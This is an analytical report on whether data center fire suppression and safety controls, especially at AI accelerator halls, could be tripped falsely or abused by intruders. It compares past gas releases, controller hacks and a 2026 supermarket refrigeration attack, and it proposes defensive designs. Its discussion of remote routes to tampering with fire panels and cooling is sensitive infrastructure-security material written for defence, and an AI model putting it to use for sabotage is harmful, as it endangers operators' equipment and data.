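Around the beginning of June 2026, a fire broke out at STT Delhi 2, a data center in New Delhi with a capacity of only 1.1 MW. According to ServerNews' *Пожар из-за литиевых АКБ в индийском ЦОД STT GDC нанёс масштабный ущерб* (2026), investigators' preliminary view was that lithium batteries had caught fire. Firefighters controlled the fire and nobody was hurt, but Google had to shut down networking equipment there and had not fully restored its service more than two weeks later. Matrix Cellular, which sells SIM cards to travelers, struggled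 to recover 20 years of data. The internet provider R2 Net estimated its loss at $2 million.

Those customers suffered more lasting harm than the customers of ING or Nasdaq, whose services returned within a day. A real fire can be worse than a false release, so an operator should not give up its suppression system to avoid one. But the Delhi fire is weak evidence against a delay or a second detector, because ServerNews does not report whether the building had a gas system or how it performed. Releasing gas 30 seconds sooner might also have changed little, because gas can put out the flames of a lithium battery fire while the cells go on heating themselves and one another. Such batteries need cooling with water and separation from the computers.

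How much a delay matters depends on how fast the fire grows. Engineers often approximate the early heat output of a fire as

Q = αt²

where t is the time since the fire took hold and α describes how fast it grows. In the usual categories, a "slow" fire reaches about 1,055 kW in ten minutes and a "fast" one in two and a half. Suppose the second detector responds after two minutes and the gas flows 30 seconds later. During the countdown, the slow fire grows from 42 to 66 kW and the fast one from 675 to 1,055 kW. Both grow by 56%, but the fast fire adds 380 kW and the slow one only 24 kW. The committee's own examples of places that may need no delay are stores of flammable liquid, aerosol-filling rooms and automated paint booths. Electronics usually smolder first, so a computer hall has less to gain from removing the countdown.

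The delay mostly makes people safer. None of these safeguards slows the evacuation alarm, and the countdown gives people time to leave. NFPA 2001 limits exposure to inert gas to five minutes when the oxygen level is above 12%, and to three minutes when it is between 10% and 12%. If a designer omits the delay, the 2024 revision requires a supervised valve to lock the gas off whenever anyone is in the room, which leaves the room without automatic gas protection during that time.

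A longer countdown, an extra detector in the vote or a valve that stays closed can each let a real fire do more damage to equipment. Blocking only remote commands need not have this effect, because detector signals and remote commands reach the panel by different routes. An operator can require a key at the panel for any change to its program. It can also remove the release function from every network connection, or never install it, without changing the detector wiring. The panel then responds to a fire as quickly as before.

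A more ambitious design would add a relay to the release circuit to guard against a panel that an intruder has already altered. The relay would close only when a separate detector, with no network connection, also senses smoke, so a false command in clean air would not release the gas. An air-sampling detector would suit this role because it normally responds before the others, so in a fire the relay would already be closed when the countdown ended. Firefighters could still discharge the gas with a manual release at the cylinders if the detectors failed.

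The extra relay adds a part that can fail. In Kenexis' example, a system that needs two devices to both work fails on demand 6.6% of the time. That figure would rise to 9.7% if the relay depended on one more such device, but only to 6.7% if either of two extra devices could close it. The second version costs more but keeps almost all of the protection, provided the devices fail independently and the relay itself is reliable. Changes to a certified panel usually need approval from the manufacturer and the local fire authority, so this design is easier to include in a new hall than to add to an old one.

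An intruder who cannot trigger a release remotely may still be able to disable the panel, if the network connection allows it. The same key can protect the settings that turn off detectors or the release function. A relay that needs constant power to stay closed can open and send a fault signal to the monitoring station if the panel loses power or stops running. The relay will not detect altered logic in a panel that keeps running, and only a program check or a test is likely to find it.

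## What these events imply for halls of AI accelerators

None of the gas releases, false alarms and attacks described so far is known to have involved a hall built for AI accelerators. How relevant they are to such a hall depends on its equipment and fire suppression, both of which have changed since ING and Nasdaq lost their disk drives.

Two more events from 2026 belong in the comparison. In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. AWS said the strikes had in some cases "required fire suppression activities that resulted in additional water damage" (Fortune, 2026). Brookings, a US think tank, writes that the strikes triggered fire suppression systems, but AWS's wording could also describe firefighters using hoses, so it is unclear whether an automatic system caused the water damage. In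 October, attackers remotely warmed the refrigerators of hundreds of French supermarkets.

### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Equipment harmed | Time to harm | Reversibility | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ING, 2016 | Planned test of the gas system | Dozens of disk drives, reportedly | Almost at once | Services back in ten hours; drives lost | Strong on the outage; moderate on noise as the cause |
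| Azure, Dublin, 2017 | Gas release during maintenance, which stopped the fans | No losses reported | Within 35 minutes | Full recovery in about seven hours | Strong; the operator's own report |
| Nasdaq, 2018 | False release, cause unknown | Disk drives and the servers that used them | Almost at once | Trading back in about five hours; hardware replaced | Strong on the damage; weak on the trigger |
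| Jane Street, before late 2012 | Dust in a smoke detector | None | Tens of minutes, if nobody had cut the power | Full recovery by the next morning | One participant's recollection |
| Petro Rabigh, 2017 | Malware on safety controllers | None reported | Minutes, in the June shutdown | Plant restarted after a week in June and ten days in August | Strong on the malware; disputed on intent |
| US facilities, 2026 | Altered programs in industrial controllers | None specified | Unknown | Good, if staff have a clean copy of the program | Strong on the disabled logic; weak on any harm |
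| AWS, March 2026 | Drone strikes, then firefighting | Buildings, power supply and wetted equipment | Unknown | Partial | Strong on the water damage; weak on what released the water |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Remote defrost commands | Fresh food | Overnight | Cooling restored; food lost | Strong on the attack; weaker on its size |

The accidents at ING and Nasdaq show that a protective system can ruin computer hardware in a building that is not on fire. Intruders have also reached the logic that keeps equipment safe, in the attacks at Petro Rabigh and in the United States. No public case involves an intruder using a protective system to damage computers, so the danger to an AI hall has to be inferred from these separate events.

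### What a current AI site contains

*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), describes several layers of data storage at AI sites. Servers keep frequently used data on local solid-state drives. Raw training data and backups are kept in object storage, a simple and very large type of store with relatively low costs. The draft doesn't specify the type of drive in this bulk layer, but much of it is probably hard disks, which are still cheaper for storing large amounts of data.

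Liquid cooling and large batteries are becoming standard. In October 2026, NVIDIA introduced a program that sets technical requirements for both (Vincent, 2026, *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint*). Many of the batteries that keep servers running through a power cut are lithium-ion, which can overheat, give off flammable gas and explode. One of three engineers who discussed data center design in *How to balance fire protection with water damage avoidance* (Consulting-Specifying Engineer) recalls a project where all the lithium-ion batteries had to go outdoors. Battery rooms inside a building may need their own detection, suppression and explosion control.

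All three engineers either describe "double-interlock" pre-action sprinklers as the usual choice for the halls or say that their projects are settling on pre-action sprinklers. A double-interlock system lets water into the pipes only after a detector has sensed a fire and a sprinkler head has opened. In a simpler pre-action system, the detector alone can fill the pipes, as happened at Jane Street. Insurers have questioned the double-interlock design because the water may arrive late in a real fire.

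Gas suppression is becoming less common in these buildings. One of the engineers considers it impractical in large data centers because air moves through them quickly. Another notes its rising cost and continuing concern about its environmental effects. US building rules also discourage operators from relying on gas alone, because a building without sprinklers in certain areas loses allowances on its size and layout. Gas remains common in small server rooms, usually alongside sprinklers.

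De Hart gives a different account in *Lessons for Data Centers in Honor of Fire Prevention Week's 100th Anniversary*, writing that the largest operators have begun adding gas systems alongside their sprinklers to protect valuable AI components. The engineers are the better guide to current practice, because De Hart works for KiddeFenwal, which sells gas systems, and the claim dates from around 2022. Still, three engineers can't speak for every large operator, and some have good reason to want both systems because the hardware is so valuable.

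Mission Critical, a trade magazine, reported some years ago that Europe favored inert gas because EU rules restrict many of the chemical alternatives. The ING, Nasdaq and Azure releases all happened in Europe. If Europe still favors inert gas, which is louder when released, a European AI site is more likely to have it than an American one.

### Which equipment noise could still damage

Disk drives in bulk storage are the only equipment at an AI site that noise is known to damage. A Siemens brochure on data center fire safety, like the company's white paper, warns only that the noise of some gas systems "can affect hard disk drives". Siemens sells quieter nozzles, so it would have a commercial reason to mention other vulnerable equipment.

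Accelerators, like solid-state drives, have no read/write head for noise to disturb. Other parts of an AI hall are harder to judge. Optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light for the cables between racks, depend on precise alignment, but their parts are fixed in place. Coolant pumps have moving parts but are built to run with constant vibration. Both are probably much less sensitive to noise than a disk drive. The low risk to all this equipment is inferred from how it works, because the noise experiments by Siemens, Dutta, Bolton's team and Sheldon's team concerned storage, and none of them published a test of accelerators, optics or pumps.

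A release like Nasdaq's would do little lasting harm in a hall with only accelerators and solid-state storage. In a room full of disks, it could still stop most of the drives and ruin some. Large object stores limit data loss by splitting each file into pieces on different drives. Suppose a store keeps 14 pieces of each file, any 10 of which can rebuild it, and a release destroys 2% of the drives at random. The chance that a particular file loses five or more pieces is about 1 in 180,000. The chance would be higher if the pieces were on neighboring drives near the same nozzle, and close to zero if the operator spread them across several rooms.

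The more likely consequence is an interruption. Training jobs read their data from storage and save checkpoints to it, so they may stall when the disks stop, even if the accelerators are in another room.

### Heat, sudden stops and water

A false alarm like those in Dublin and at Jane Street could stop the fans in an AI hall. Liquid cooling would still remove most of the heat unless the alarm also stopped the pumps. In newer US buildings, an alarm may also start smoke exhaust fans automatically. The 2024 International Building Code, the model for most US building rules, moves data centers into a category in which larger ones need smoke exhaust systems, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer. In a false alarm, these fans could draw cooled air out of the hall, which matters less where liquid does most of the cooling.

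If the chips do get too hot, they switch off, and the operator loses computing time. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. Operators therefore save checkpoints frequently. A standard approximation for the best interval between them is

interval ≈ √(2 × s × M)

where s is the time it takes to save a checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. If saving takes one minute and a failure occurs every three hours, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. A sudden stop would then erase about ten minutes of work on average. The loss of a day or more that Pontecorvo described would apply to a job that saves its progress much less often.

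Restarting the hall would probably take longer than repeating the lost work. A spare can replace a failed machine within minutes, but a false alarm may stop every machine, the network and the storage together. The Dublin outage lasted almost seven hours. If a cluster of 100,000 accelerators sat idle for seven hours, it would lose 700,000 accelerator-hours, worth $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. That is a substantial loss, but a tiny fraction of the billions of dollars such a cluster costs.

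Water could do far more expensive damage in an accelerator hall, because a single rack of current accelerators can cost millions of dollars and liquid cooling does not make its electronics waterproof. A double-interlock sprinkler system makes an accidental soaking less likely. At Jane Street, it would have kept the pipes dry until a sprinkler head opened. It would not have saved the equipment if the room had become hot enough to open a head, because the alarm had already met the system's other condition for releasing water. Liquid cooling also helps, because less of the heat reaches the ceiling.

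The same design limits what an intruder could do with a releasing panel. Heat opens an ordinary sprinkler head mechanically, and a command from the panel cannot open it.

The AWS case shows that a building under physical attack may need water, whatever its designers intended. Better controls on false releases would not have helped, because the danger was real.

### What the controller attacks mean for an AI site

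Most AI halls have no exact counterpart to Petro Rabigh's safety controllers, so an attack like Triton's would need a different target. The 2026 attacks on ordinary industrial controllers are more relevant, since cooling plants and power equipment often use such controllers. An intruder who removed a limit from a cooling controller could cause an overheating alarm, but the chips would still measure their own temperature and switch off. The chips' shutdown wouldn't protect pumps, transformers or batteries.

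Disabling a protection would matter most in a battery room, where a real fire is more likely than in the hall. If such a room has a serious fire once in 100 years and its detection is disabled for six months, the chance of a serious fire in that time is 1 in 200. An attacker could not count on a fire, but an undetected one could do far more damage than a false release. Early detection is especially useful for lithium-ion batteries because they can give off gas before they burn.

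### How exposed the controls are

*One in five data centre assets one hop from hackers* (Tarre, 2026) describes a study by the security company Claroty of more than 750,000 devices at large data centers. Nearly one in five was a single network step from a system that attackers could reach. The devices included cooling, power and building management equipment. Tarre does not list fire panels among them, although a building management system may be connected to one. The study counts possible routes for intrusion, not successful intrusions, and Claroty sells products to close such routes.

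*見えないアタックサーフェス* ("An Invisible Attack Surface"), by the security company Trend Micro, identified 6,300 industrial and building controls that anyone could reach over the internet and that were within a kilometer of 1,063 US data centers. The exposure rate was 13.1% for data centers built since 2021 and 4.9% for those built before 2010. Trend Micro suggests that faster construction may be linked to greater exposure.

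These figures are weaker evidence about data centers than they seem, because a circle with a one-kilometer radius covers about three square kilometers, which can include offices, shops and hospitals with their own controls. Newer data centers may also be in areas with more recent, better-connected buildings. The study did identify some equipment designed for data centers, so part of the exposure probably does come from them. TrendAI, the company's research arm, warns that a loss of cooling can quickly trigger heat alarms and automatic protection.

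Fire panels can have serious flaws. In 2024, a CISA advisory listed flaws in fire protection systems with a severity score of 10 out of 10. In 2025, CISA gave a score of 9.3 to flaws that could let an attacker remotely operate or disable another manufacturer's fire panel.

The advisories make remote tampering with a fire panel credible, but there is no good public estimate of how many panels at AI sites are exposed to it. Severity scores rate what an attacker could do to a panel within reach, without accounting for how many data centers use that panel or whether they connect it to a network.

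### The attack on French supermarkets

Martin (2026) reported in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* that, during the night of 11–12 October 2026, attackers interfered with refrigeration controls at stores belonging to several competing French chains. They remotely triggered the defrost function, and fresh food spoiled. Defrosting is a normal part of a refrigerator's operation, so the attackers could do harm by running it at the wrong time, without breaking the equipment. A false release of fire suppressant damages a data center in much the same way.

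The number of stores hit is uncertain. *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026) gives a total of about 700. *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*, in Le Monde Informatique, lists at least 300 Intermarché and Netto stores, fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores, about 30 Monoprix stores and several E.Leclerc stores. These add up to well under 700 unless the true Intermarché and Netto count is far above 300. *Une faille de sécurité dans des réfrigérateurs*, on the French site Developpez, puts the losses at several million euros. If the total were €5 million across 700 stores, the average loss would be only about €7,000 a store, so the attack was serious because it hit so many stores on the same night.

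Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, told a Senate committee on 21 October that the attackers had used no advanced technique. The stores' controls were directly reachable from the internet, with no firewall and only weak passwords, according to Le Monde Informatique. ANSSI's findings point to a weakness that the stores shared. They do not establish that anyone broke into a common management system, which had seemed possible at first because the owner of Intermarché and Netto said that the controllers' Danish manufacturer, Danfoss, managed the affected systems. Such a system would have given an intruder a single way into many stores.

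A company with several AI sites could have either problem, because it may buy the same panels and cooling controls for every site, hire one contractor to maintain them and manage them all from one place. Suppose that intruders have a 1% chance of getting into each site in a given year. The chance that they get into both a main site and its backup is 1 in 10,000 if the sites are independent, but 1 in 100 if one login opens both. The average number of sites they enter is the same in either case. ING and Nasdaq could recover because their backup sites were unaffected.

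Separate logins for each site would remove much of this risk, as would a central system that can read from the panels but can't send them commands. The owner often decides whether to adopt such rules. Since 2014, ANSSI has advised against connecting industrial controls directly to the internet, but it can't require supermarkets to comply.

The comparison with refrigeration is limited because food spoils if it stays warm for a few hours, while a chip can switch itself off and restart later. According to Martin, Claroty's researchers had earlier shown that a compromised refrigeration controller could stop cooling while reporting normal temperatures. False readings on a building's screens would delay the response of an AI hall's staff, but they would not disable the chips' thermal protection.

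### Published threat assessments

No published threat assessment of AI data centers appears to examine fire suppression or safety shutdown systems in any detail. Guo and Tomlinson note that attacks on power and cooling can interrupt service, but leave operational technology to a separate project. That project was still under way in July 2026, when NIST held a workshop with a session on the security of AI data center facilities (NIST, 2026).

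Other assessments focus on different targets. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, drew on 21 experts. Its summary prioritizes stolen AI models, secrets that leak through hardware emissions, and tampering with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. The summary does not mention fire systems, and it notes that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US policy group, focuses on models, checkpoints and training runs in its analysis of gaps in existing standards.

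The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* warns that as data centers' main buildings become more secure, attackers may turn to substations, cooling systems, water supplies and contractors.

The most direct public warning about fire suppression comes from Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official. He told Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) that people overlook the technology behind cooling, fire suppression and access control, and that someone who compromised it "could essentially shut down all those computers". Ferrante gave no example, and he leads the cybersecurity practice of a consulting firm that could benefit from such concern. However, the published assessments do overlook this technology.

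### Whether protective systems are an attractive route for sabotage

People who consider this a serious threat argue that a releasing panel can act without an operator's approval, so an intruder who controls it may not need to defeat any other safeguard, and that one action can affect a whole hall. Operators may also be poorly prepared for that, since companies have had few real opportunities to practice moving their work to another site, according to Bloomberg Government. Bloomberg Government also reports that even a slight disruption can have long-term consequences for AI training.

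The opposing view is that these systems are poor weapons because engineers design them to fail safely. Petro Rabigh's controllers stopped the refinery without damaging it, and Microsoft recovered from the Dublin release in a day. Frequent checkpoints make the claimed long-term consequences for training unlikely, unless the interruption destroys stored data or happens repeatedly. An intruder who can reach a building's controls could also attack its power or cooling directly, and may gain little by attacking the fire system instead.

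A false release is also easy to notice, which is a drawback for some attackers. The operator would notice it at once, restart from a checkpoint and begin looking for the intruder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on how states might respond to a rival's AI project, ranks their options from least to most open. Spying comes first, then covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that the finished AI performs badly. Cyberattacks on chip cooling or nearby power plants come later, for cases where "subtlety proves too constraining". A false release would belong with these overt attacks.

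An attacker who wants publicity or immediate disruption has less reason to avoid attention. CyberAv3ngers left political messages on the screens of the controllers it broke into, and the attackers in France must have expected stores to notice the spoiled food. Such groups might attack a well-known AI company solely to cause an outage.

The argument that outages are recoverable is also weaker if they recur. A hall loses 0.08% of a year's computing time to one seven-hour outage, but would lose about 4% if one happened every week. Intruders would have difficulty causing weekly outages, because after the first or second, staff could disconnect the panel from the network and post people to watch for fires. But if staff mistook the first outage for a fault, as Petro Rabigh did, the intruders would have time to try again.

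Protective systems are probably poor weapons against a typical new US hall, which has double-interlock sprinklers and solid-state storage beside the accelerators. A false alarm there would most likely interrupt computing for hours. This conclusion is weaker for a room of disk drives protected by inert gas, or for a battery room where an intruder has disabled detection. It is also weaker where one login gives access to the controls of several sites, because an attack could then remove the backup needed for recovery.
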